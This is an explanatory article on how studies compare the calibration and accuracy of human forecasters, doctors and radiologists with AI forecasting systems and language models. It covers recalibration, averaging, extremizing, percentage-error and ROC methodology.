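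*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another forecasting system that also uses Platt scaling as its last step. On two rounds of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. The report argues in an appendix that language models hedge their forecasts towards 50%. If so, the correction has to push forecasts away from 50%. On exam questions, models are usually overconfident and need the opposite correction, so a correction fitted to one task can worsen calibration on the other.

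### The gain for Metaculus bots

Metaculus reports that Platt scaling improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). The yes/no improvement is nearly as large as the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench in early 2026, although the questions and systems differ. Applying a correction of that size to only one side could decide a close comparison.

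The figure comes from a calibration analysis of bot forecasts from the first and second quarters of 2025. It is hard to trace further because Metaculus's list of its published bot analyses has no separate entry for it, and the second-quarter report doesn't mention Platt scaling. Metaculus's summary of the result doesn't say whether the correction was tested on different questions from those used to fit it, or how the same correction would have affected the Pros.

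Some of the gain may come from learning how often the answer is "No". In the second quarter, 80% of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's bot tournament resolved "No". Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Platt scaling would change every answer to 20% and improve the score to 0.16, without any knowledge of the individual questions. The bots were much better than that, but one bot maker described a bias towards "Yes" as a major issue. Correcting such a bias is useful as long as later tournaments have a similar share of "No" answers.

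### Why the average of calibrated people is underconfident

Averaging needs no past outcomes and treats everyone alike, but it can make the combined forecast underconfident even when each person is calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two people each see a separate signal that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% when their signal points to "yes" and 20% when it points to "no", so both are perfectly calibrated. If both signals point to "yes", each multiplies the odds by 4, so the joint odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%.

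| Signals | Share of cases | Average forecast | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One of each | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both "no" | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average has an ECE of 0.096, although each person's ECE is zero. It is still more accurate than either person, with a Brier score of 0.131 against 0.160. Someone who knew both signals and combined them correctly would score 0.118.

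Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the general result. Any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts, with positive weights, is uncalibrated and not extreme enough. For two forecasters the argument is short. If $p_1$ is calibrated, then $E[p_1Y]=E[p_1^2]$, where $Y$ is the outcome, and the same goes for $p_2$. Let $\bar p=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$. Then

$$E[\bar pY]-E[\bar p^2]=w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

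The left side would be zero if the average were calibrated, but the right side is positive whenever the two people sometimes disagree. Dividing the right side by the variance of $\bar p$ and adding 1 gives the slope of the best straight line relating outcomes to the average forecast. In the example the slope is 1.47, so when the average forecast rises by 10 points, the event's frequency rises by nearly 15.

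Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora (2004) that averaging two different calibrated probability densities always gives an uncalibrated one, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains that the combined forecast is too spread out. If two experts give bell-shaped forecasts with 90% intervals of 10 to 20 and 20 to 30, the averaged density has a 90% interval of about 11 to 29, while averaging their quantiles gives 15 to 25. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that quantile averages are sharper in this way, though not always better calibrated.

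All of this assumes calibrated individuals. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, averages lose sharpness as forecasters disagree more, which can help when the forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two people in the example overreact to their signals and say 94% instead of 80%. Each is overconfident by 14 points, but their average, 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree, is perfectly calibrated.

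### Making averages more extreme

The usual remedy for an underconfident average is to push it away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing:

$$\hat p=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With an exponent of $a=2$, 80% becomes 94%. This transformation is Platt scaling with $b=0$, as *AIA Forecaster* also points out, so analysts have to estimate the exponent from past outcomes too.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why the averages of real forecasters need to be made more extreme. One is the scale-end effect described earlier. If everyone should say 95% but half err ten points low and half ten points high, the reports are 85% and 100%, since no report can exceed 100%, and they average 92.5%. The other reason is missing information. As *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarizes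 it, forecasters moderate their answers according to how much they feel they don't know, and the average keeps that moderation even when the group knows a lot collectively. Taking the median avoids the scale-end effect but not the effect of missing information. Baron and colleagues found that the formula above could approximately remove both effects, with different exponents for the mean and the median.

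Satopää and colleagues (2014) average the forecasters' log odds instead of their probabilities and then multiply the result by a factor fitted to past outcomes. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, their method beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

The right exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. In the two-signal example, it is 2. If both forecasters had read the same report, the second 80% forecast would add no information, and the exponent would be 1.

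Extremizing can even push in the wrong direction. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that it can add miscalibration when forecasters share a biased prior, meaning a common starting point away from 50%. If the event in the example has a 10% chance before anyone sees a signal, each person says 31% after a "yes" signal, and the two signals together justify 64%. Extremizing the average with $a=2$ lowers the forecast to 16%. This problem matters in practice for forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolve "No". To address it, Peker and Wilkening's method estimates the shared prior before adjusting anything.

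### A crowd against one model

A study that compares the median of several experts with one model's forecast is comparing a group with an individual. In the earlier example with two people, a model given only one of the two signals is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.160, while the people's average has an ECE of 0.096 and a Brier score of 0.131. The model looks better calibrated than the experts, although each expert is also perfectly calibrated. With the overconfident pair, the average would look perfectly calibrated even though neither person is.

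A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of ForecastBench results raised the same objection about accuracy. The benchmark compared single models with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

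The same mismatch appears in Metaculus's analysis of the fourth quarter of 2024, which compared the median of ten Pros with a single top bot. Both were well calibrated, and the Pros led because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The median's calibration doesn't establish how well calibrated a typical Pro was. The later tournaments used teams of up to ten bots, which is fairer.

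Analysts can also choose whether to score the experts' average forecast or average their individual scores. In the two-signal example, these give 0.131 and 0.160, and the difference is the average squared distance between each person's forecast and the average forecast. A model that scored 0.145 would do better than the experts' average score but worse than their average forecast.

### Repeated runs are not different people

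A model's forecasts are often averages too. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's own bots ran the same prompt five times and submitted a combination of the five forecasts, so the median of a team of ten could rest on dozens of runs. One bot maker found that five runs of OpenAI's o4-mini easily beat a single run of its o1, and guessed that one run of o1 was worth two or three of o4-mini. Among the 19 bot makers who answered a survey, those who combined forecasts scored about 1,800 points more than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 1,017 to 2,582. (They may also have been better at everything else.)

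Averaging a model's runs mostly removes noise. If the model's evidence supports 70% but each run gives 50% or 90% with equal chance, a run that gives 90% is overconfident by 20 points, while the average of many runs is close to 70%. This average doesn't need extremizing (moving further from 50%), because the runs share the same training and often the same search results. People who have read different things or worked in different hospitals bring separate evidence, so their average may need it.

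An extremizing exponent that suits people can make a model's forecasts overconfident. If two experts each give 80% based on independent evidence, the correct combined forecast is 94%. But if 20 runs of a model give 80% because they all found the same article, the correct forecast is still 80%, and extremizing it to 94% makes the model overconfident by 14 points. Similarly, close agreement among repeated runs of GPT-4 is weaker evidence than close agreement among doctors.

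Real cases fall between these extremes. The Pros could see each other's work, so their forecasts already drew on much of the same evidence. Some bot makers include models from different companies, hoping the models will make different errors.

### Bright Line Watch's pessimistic experts

Researchers sometimes recalibrate people's forecasts but not the AI systems' forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, regularly asks experts for the probability of events such as election violence. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared these forecasts with the known outcomes of 69 negative events, with an average of 254 expert forecasts per event. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of the events happened. Events that individual experts rated above 90% happened 61% of the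 time.

Little fitted a smooth curve, a generalized additive model with a logit link, to predict how often events happen given the probability experts assigned them. The method is like Platt scaling but allows a more flexible curve. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Expert forecasts | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Always answering 22% would also have scored about 0.17, so the raw median was no more accurate than the base rate, although nobody knew that base rate in advance. The adjusted scores are probably too favorable, because Little does not describe any test on events left out of the fit, and 69 events, many about the same elections, are few for fitting a flexible curve.

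The curve barely changes very high medians but lowers a median of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, because only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Extremizing with $a=2$ would instead have raised the 70% to 84%. The experts' main problem was shared pessimism, and pushing the median away from 50% would have made it worse.

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists about six possible events. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) plots the experts' raw medians and calibrated forecasts beside forecasts from the Metaculus community and three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The calibration again uses a generalized additive model fitted to the group's past expert medians and their outcomes.

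Experts, Metaculus and three AI systems forecast whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The calibrated expert forecast was 14%, Metaculus was at 17%, and the AI systems ranged from 26% to 42%. Little's earlier curve turns a raw median of 50% into 14%. If the 2026 curve is similar, the experts' raw median was higher than all three AI forecasts, and calibration moved it below them.

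Bright Line Watch also asked the experts how likely each attempt was to succeed if someone made it. The group had no past forecasts of that kind to learn from, so it left those answers unadjusted. For the investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, the experts' overall figure of 39% is the product of a calibrated probability of an attempt and an unadjusted 79% chance that an attempt leads to charges. Bright Line Watch warns that the experts are probably too pessimistic in these conditional answers as well.

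It also did not recalibrate the AI systems. A matching correction would have needed a record of their past errors on such events, and Mantic had been forecasting these questions only since the previous year. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecast dates ranging from June 16 for Mantic to August 11 for Metaculus. Four of the six events concern 2027 and 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether the adjustment helped. Publishing the raw medians as well at least lets readers see what the adjustment did.

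### When correcting one side makes sense

People who use forecasting systems rarely see a model's raw forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and maximum. A hospital that plans to buy software with a built-in correction should test it with the correction on, because the correction is part of the product. If its doctors will go on giving raw estimates, comparing those estimates with the software's corrected ones is a fair way to decide which to use.

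The comparison is then between two ways of producing a number, so a result in the software's favor doesn't mean that the model judges its own uncertainty better than doctors do. The hospital might also be able to correct the doctors' estimates. Training people to be better calibrated has proved difficult, but correcting their answers afterwards takes little effort, as Bright Line Watch's experts show. Metaculus did something similar with the Metaculus Prediction, which combined human forecasts, gave more weight to people with good track records and extremized the result. A raw human crowd may therefore perform worse than the adjusted one a buyer could use.

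A recalibration map can also become wrong when the model is updated, the prompt changes or the mix of patients shifts. For forecasts, developers often fit the map on questions that have already resolved. If some of the answers appeared in the model's training data or search results, its confidence on those questions will look justified, and the map will leave it overconfident about future events.

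A developer can recalibrate a medical model by running it on thousands of old records with known outcomes. A doctor might take years to see that many patients, and often never learns what happened to them. The model would have this advantage even if doctors were better at judging their own uncertainty.

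## Clinical studies that ask doctors and models for probabilities

The most direct way to compare doctors with a model is to ask both for the probability of the same thing in the same patients. Many studies that seem to make this comparison ask for something else. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and eleven language models sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes, and the researchers measured agreement with a gold standard, so the study had no probabilities to check for calibration. Other studies compare a model with clinical scores instead of doctors' own estimates. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes one in which ChatGPT-4 predicted outcomes after cardiac arrest with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.83 for the scores.

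### Five written cases

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US practitioners on paper between June 2018 and November 2019. The respondents were 290 doctors in training, 202 fully qualified doctors, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. One case described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors for breast cancer. Practitioners estimated the probability that she had the disease at three points: before a mammogram, after a positive result, and after a negative result. Three other cases covered pneumonia, cardiac ischemia (poor blood flow to the heart), and urinary tract infection.

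The fifth required only arithmetic. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%.

In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put each case to GPT-4 100 times. Much stronger models have since replaced it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, did the same with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Both teams compared the answers with reference probabilities, which a panel of doctors had agreed on for the original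 survey after a review of published research. If $r$ is the reference and $p_i$ are the $N$ answers, the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|p_i-r|$$

The table gives the median answer in percent, with the mean absolute error in percentage points in brackets.

| Question | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42 | 80 (47.3) | 72 (39.5) | 70 (31.6) |
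| after positive | 46–65 | 95 (38.4) | 95 (38.5) | 95 (37.5) |
| after negative | 10–19 | 50 (39.5) | 25 (10.7) | 29 (14.8) |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 (8.3) | 1 (1.2) | 0.3 (0.2) |
| after positive | 3–9 | 50 (47.5) | 8 (4.4) | 3 (3.5) |
| after negative | below 0.05 | 5 (11.2) | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Cardiac ischemia, before test | 1–4 | 10 (11.8) | 3 (1.3) | 5 (2.4) |
| after positive | 2–11 | 70 (56.2) | 69 (56.5) | 11 (5.7) |
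| after negative | 0.4–3 | 5 (8.6) | 5 (4.0) | 2 (1.0) |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 20 (32.2) | 26 (26.2) | 15 (13.8) |
| after positive | 0–8 | 80 (62.2) | 90 (87.8) | 90 (78.2) |
| after negative | 0–0.1 | 5 (11.8) | 5 (7.3) | 1 (1.8) |

GPT-4 had a smaller mean error than the practitioners before testing and after a negative result in every case, and it answered the arithmetic questions almost perfectly. After a positive result in the other four cases, it did much better than the practitioners on breast cancer, about as well on pneumonia and ischemia, and worse on the urinary infection. o1-preview was also further off than the practitioners after the positive urine culture. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the o1-preview study, reports that the model outperformed physicians in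 all experiments, but that isn't true of every question.

These are errors against a reference, and they don't measure calibration. The woman with the mammogram doesn't exist, so nobody can count how often patients like her turned out to have cancer when a practitioner said 50%. The panel's range takes the place of that count. Where the practitioners said 50% and the panel said 3% to 9%, no plausible mistake by the panel would rescue them. Smaller differences are less secure, and five cases can't show how well someone's estimates match outcomes over a year of real patients. Morgan and colleagues also published the cases and the reference ranges in April 2021, so they may have been in the models' training data. (If GPT-4 had memorized them, though, it would hardly have said 90% for the urinary infection.)

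The practitioners may not have meant their numbers as pure probabilities either. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest that doctors may factor the harm of missing a disease into the probability they state. If a patient has a probability $p$ of disease, treatment is worthwhile when missing the disease is at least $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as treating a healthy person. At a 15% chance of pneumonia, that ratio is 5.7, and many doctors would consider missing pneumonia at least 5.7 times as bad as giving an unneeded course of antibiotics. In the survey, 72.5% of practitioners would have given antibiotics even after a negative chest X-ray. Some of them may have written 50% because it seemed to fit their decision to treat.

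Two equal errors can also have different causes. Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds after a test by the odds before it to measure how much the result changed the estimate. The same calculation can be applied to the models' median estimates. GPT-4 put the chance of cardiac ischemia at 2.5% before a stress test, which is within the reference range, and at 68.7% after a positive result. Its odds rose from 0.026 to 2.19, a factor of about 86, whereas published research supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. The practitioners started too high, at 10%, and their odds rose by a factor of 21. After the positive result, GPT-4 and the practitioners were both off by about 56 percentage points on average. The medians for o1-preview imply a factor of 2.3.

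### When the closer median has the larger error

The urinary infection case actually described asymptomatic bacteriuria, which is bacteria in the urine without an infection that needs treatment, so the reference probability before testing was 0% to 1%. The practitioners' median estimate of 20% was closer to this range than GPT-4's 26%, but GPT-4 had a lower mean error (26.2 points, compared with 32.2 for the practitioners).

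Rodman and colleagues point to the spread of the answers as the likely reason. The middle half of GPT-4's answers ran from 20% to 30%, and the middle half of the practitioners' from 10% to 50%. Almost every answer was above the reference, so the mean error is roughly the average answer minus half a percentage point, which puts the average answer at about 27% for GPT-4 and 33% for the practitioners. No answer could be below 0%, but at least a quarter of the practitioners said 50% or more, which pulled their average far above their median. At least half of the practitioners said 20% or less, which is closer to the reference than GPT-4's median answer.

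The same thing happened with ischemia after a negative test. Both medians were 5%, but the practitioners' mean error was more than twice GPT-4's.

A patient who sees one randomly chosen practitioner could get any of the estimates in the spread, so the mean error is a fair measure of what that patient can expect, but not of how much practitioners know compared with models. The practitioners differ in training and experience, while 100 runs of GPT-4 differ only because its text generation is random. To match the human sample, Rodman and colleagues would have needed many different models. The practitioners' median is also a group estimate, which can be much more accurate than most of the individual estimates.

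Low variation isn't always an advantage. After the positive urine culture, GPT-4 made nearly the same mistake every time. At least three quarters of its runs put the probability of infection at 90% or more, while a quarter of the practitioners put it at 30% or less. According to Rodman and colleagues, some practitioners had recognized that the man didn't have an infection.

### Percentage errors on rare diseases

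Rodman and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the reference:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|p_i-r|}{r}$$

After a negative mammogram, the practitioners were off by an average of 11.2 points and GPT-4 by 0.2. As percentages of the reference, those errors become 45,000% and 751%. The reference was "below 0.05%", and the published figures imply that the divisor was the midpoint, 0.025%:

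$$\frac{11.2}{0.025}=448=44{,}800\%$$

which is 45,000% after rounding. With 0.05% as the divisor, both percentages would have been about half as large, though nobody's answer would have changed.

On a single question, dividing both errors by the reference doesn't change the ratio between them. The practitioners' error is about 60 times GPT-4's in both points and percentages. Problems arise when a reader compares or averages different questions. After a negative chest X-ray, the practitioners were off by 39.5 points, or 272%. Their error after a negative mammogram was less than a third as large in points but 165 times as large in percentages. Across the twelve questions in the table, the negative mammogram and the negative urine culture account for 82% of the practitioners' total percentage error but 6% of their total error in points.

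Percentage error also favors low estimates, because an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. Someone who answered 0% to everything would have an error of 100% on every question with a nonzero reference. That is lower than the practitioners' error on eleven of the twelve questions and GPT-4's on eight. If the reference is zero, as in the second arithmetic question, any other answer has an infinite percentage error.

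The measure is sensible in one respect, because an error of five percentage points matters much more when the true probability is near zero than when it is 50%. Telling a woman with a clear mammogram that she has a 5% chance of cancer, for example, could lead to a lot of unnecessary testing. But an analyst can show how serious an error is by giving the estimate next to the reference, without using a percentage in the tens of thousands.

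### Real patients after a brain hemorrhage

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, who had had a ruptured brain aneurysm. After such a rupture, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply, typically between days 3 and 14. A panel that hadn't seen any of the predictions decided that 60 of the patients had developed the condition and 141 had not. The other 15 cases were unclear, so the main analysis covered 201 patients.

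OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two intensive care specialists assessed each patient three times, first with data from day 1, then with day 3 added, and then with day 5 added. The model gave a whole-number probability from 0 to 100. To limit fatigue, the researchers asked the specialists to choose one of four ranges (0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%), and then converted the ranges to 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%.

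| AUROC | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, percentages | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.5, sorted into the four ranges | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| Average of the two specialists | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.773 |

Ay and colleagues decided beforehand to call the model "non-inferior" if the 95% interval for its AUROC minus a specialist's stayed above −0.10. When predictions were given as percentages, the model met this criterion every time. The margin is generous, since 0.10 is almost half the amount by which the specialists' AUROC exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing.

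The second row shows how much the response format matters. Sorting creates ties, for example between a patient at 45% who develops ischemia and one at 30% who doesn't. On day 1, it lowered the model's AUROC by 0.037, more than the original gap between the model and either specialist. The model then failed the test against both. The difference from the first specialist was −0.058 (interval −0.109 to −0.012), so the model ranked patients worse than that specialist when both used the same response format.

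Whether those terms are fair is debatable. Sorting discards distinctions in the model's scores, but the specialists might have made similar ones if the researchers had asked them for percentages. The average of the two specialists' ratings has a similar advantage over each specialist's own ratings, because it can take seven values instead of four and so has fewer ties.

The model's apparent improvement with more data is also doubtful. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients already had signs of ischemia, so some of the later data may have described the outcome. Without those patients, the model's AUROC was 0.706 on day 1 and 0.710 with all the data.

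#### Calibration on one side only

Ay and colleagues fitted the same two-number formula as Platt scaling to the model's predictions, where perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. On day 1 the slope was 0.81 and the intercept −0.04, neither clearly different from perfect. With all the data, the slope was 0.97 but the intercept was −0.35, so patients given a 40% risk had an actual risk of about 32%. The model's Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, which is 10% to 13% better than the 0.209 it would have scored by always stating the overall rate of 30%.

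The specialists' calibration is much harder to judge because it depends on the conversion, so Ay and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The ranges allow a rough check without conversion. If a specialist is calibrated, between 26% and 50% of the patients they place in the 26–50% range should develop ischemia, apart from chance variation. But this check can't detect a small difference in calibration between a specialist and the model.

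### Less false reassurance, but not better ranking

The model and the specialists also labeled each patient's risk as low, moderate or high. Ay and colleagues counted how often each gave a "low" label to a patient who later developed ischemia, which they called false reassurance. Across three assessments of each of 60 such patients, the model gave a "low" label 12 times out of 180 (7%), and the specialists 25 times (14%) and 36 times (20%).

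The model rated risk as "low" in only 22% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists, which makes its apparent safety advantage less clear. A doctor who never rated anyone low-risk would never give false reassurance, but would be no use for deciding whom to watch closely. Among patients who never developed ischemia, for whom "low" was the right label, the model used it 31% of the time and the specialists about 53%.

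Per assessment, the model falsely reassured about 6 fewer patients than the average specialist, but it also withheld the "low" label from about 32 more patients who stayed well. That is roughly five extra false alarms for each additional missed case it avoided. By Nixon and colleagues' reasoning, the trade is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about five times as bad as monitoring someone unnecessarily, which may well be true of a dangerous and treatable complication. The specialists could have made a similar trade by saying "low" less often. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff for "low", provides no evidence that the model ranked patients better.

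The cutoff may also depend on the prompt. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* examined deaths in intensive care after a different kind of brain hemorrhage and found that models' classifications varied substantially between prompting strategies. Ay and colleagues used one fixed prompt, in Turkish.

The model also stated its confidence in each risk estimate. Ay and colleagues conclude that this confidence was unreliable, partly because about a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because being right three quarters of the time would be good calibration if most of those scores were in the high 70s. The better evidence is that average confidence was nearly the same for correct predictions (about 74) and wrong ones (about 73), which is a failure of discrimination.

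### Predicting a blood cancer test

Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, collected predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. At Stanford, three hematologists who had ordered a genetic test for blood cancers estimated the chance that it would find a disease-causing mutation, choosing from six ranges from "<10%" to ">90%". A fourth hematologist made the same estimates from the patients' charts. The model, a random forest (a statistical method that combines many decision trees), gave exact percentages. It was trained on 3,472 earlier orders of the same test, whereas GPT-5.5 had no such training for its task in Antalya. The doctors could read clinic notes that the model didn't have.

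The AUROC was 0.77 for the model, 0.78 for the ordering doctors and 0.72 for the fourth hematologist, with intervals about 0.2 wide. Kim and colleagues also report that averaging the ordering doctor's estimate with the model's seemed to improve calibration. They base this on a Brier score of 0.21 for that average, compared with 0.36 for the ordering doctor alone and 0.26 for the average of the ordering doctor's and a second doctor's estimates. The intervals overlap, and a Brier score measures more than calibration.

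The choice of cases may explain much of the improvement. Kim and colleagues asked for second opinions only where the ordering doctor and the model were on opposite sides of 50%, so these scores probably cover only those cases. Suppose the doctor's forecast is 95%, the model's is 30%, and such tests are positive half the time. The doctor's expected Brier score is 0.45, the average of the two forecasts (62.5%) scores 0.27, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Averaging the doctor's forecast with any number below 50% would therefore improve the score substantially, even if that number were unrelated to the test result.

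The ordering doctors chose ">90%" very often, which is consistent with overconfidence. But Kim and colleagues don't say in the main text what number they used for that range, so readers can't tell how much of the doctors' Brier score comes from converting ranges to numbers.

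## Image-reading studies that set doctors' categories against algorithm scores

Radiologists rarely state a probability. In breast screening they decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, and in diagnostic work they assign the images to a numbered category. An algorithm usually scores each image on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100. Most studies comparing radiologists with algorithms use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC.

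To draw the curve, a researcher picks a cutoff and counts every image that scores above it as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. Lowering the cutoff catches more cancers but also gives more healthy patients a positive result. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible cutoff.

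A radiologist who only says yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, and so supplies a single point instead of a curve. The point's position depends on how readily the radiologist says yes as well as on skill. If a researcher computes an AUROC from such decisions anyway, all the "yes" images are tied with each other, and so are all the "no" images. Counting ties as half, the result is simply

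$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$$

Comparing doctors' categories with an algorithm's continuous scores can put the doctors at a considerable disadvantage. Gallas, Chen and colleagues ran five mammography studies for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with 20 radiologists in each, and reported them in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. The radiologists first decided whether to recall each woman, and then gave a finer score within that decision. In one of the studies, their decisions on digital mammograms had an average sensitivity of 68% and specificity of 61%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65. The same radiologists' finer scores gave 0.70. An algorithm that only matched the radiologists would have appeared 0.05 better if its continuous scores had been compared with their recall decisions.

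### Why averaging readers understates them

Suppose two radiologists are equally good at telling cancers from healthy images, but one recalls women more readily than the other. Their points lie on the same curve, which has an area of 0.92. An algorithm's curve is slightly lower, with an area of 0.91. The table gives sensitivities at three levels of specificity, assuming that the scores for cancers and healthy images have bell-shaped distributions of equal spread.

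| Specificity | Readers' shared curve | Average of the two readers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 93% (lenient reader) | | 92% |
| 81% | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| 93% | 69% (strict reader) | | 65% |

The algorithm has lower sensitivity than each of the two readers at that reader's own specificity. But it beats the readers' average, which is 81% for both sensitivity and specificity, by three percentage points. This is because the average lies halfway along the straight line between the readers' points, and the algorithm's ROC curve bulges above the middle of that line.

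Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used averages of this kind. They recommend a method from meta-analysis that models the readers' sensitivities and specificities jointly and fits a summary curve, and they apply it to several well-known studies, including these three.

| Task | Human readers | AI's AUROC | Readers' summary AUROC (95% interval) |
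|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Knee MRI, any abnormality | Radiologists and orthopedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In Esteva and colleagues' skin cancer study, the dermatologists' average point fell below the AI's curve, but only 4 of the 22 dermatologists seem to have been worse than that average. When the dermatologists are compared using a summary curve, they do better than the AI. For pneumonia, the AI still does better, but with so few radiologists the interval is too wide to support the original claim of a significant difference.

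The dermatologists' area of 0.97 is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the points off published figures by eye, and the area includes parts of the curve where there were no dermatologists' points, so it depends on the shape they chose to fit. The simple average is still a fair description of what a patient can expect from a randomly chosen reader, but it understates the readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy cases.

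Neither method measures calibration, because the dermatologists decided only whether to biopsy. A dermatologist who biopsies at a 5% risk of cancer and one who waits for 20% will have different points on the curve, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

### BI-RADS categories and their probabilities

Breast radiologists have categories with official probabilities of cancer. These categories are part of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), and the American College of Radiology (ACR) released its latest manual in December 2025. The probabilities in the table come from the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025). The last column shows the result of applying the linear formula to the numbers 1 to 5.

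| Category | Official probability | Linear conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Negative | essentially 0% | 0% |
| 2: Benign | essentially 0% | 25% |
| 3: Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | 50% |
| 4A: Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | 75% |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | 75% |
| 4C: High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | 75% |
| 5: Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | 100% |

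The band for category 3 covers two percentage points and the band for category 4 as a whole covers 93, so equal steps in category number do not correspond to equal steps in probability. A radiologist whose category 3 findings prove cancerous 1% of the time is within the official band, but the linear formula would score that radiologist as overconfident by 49 percentage points.

The category numbers aren't in order of suspicion. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. The large screening trial that supplied Gallas and colleagues' mammograms counted categories 0, 4 and 5 as positive. An analyst who ranked women by the raw number would place those in category 0 below women with normal mammograms, which would worsen AUROC as well as calibration.

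Using the middle of each band is better, but still creates errors. *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, a study of breast MRI, reports that 14.2% of suspicious lesions in category 4A proved to be cancer, 41.2% in 4B and 77.2% in 4C. The midpoints are about 6%, 30% and 72.5%, so an analyst who used them would find the radiologists underconfident in all three categories, by 11 points in 4B. But the 4B and 4C rates are inside their official bands. The 4A rate is above its band, though its 95% interval of 9.3% to 20.4% just includes the band's upper limit.

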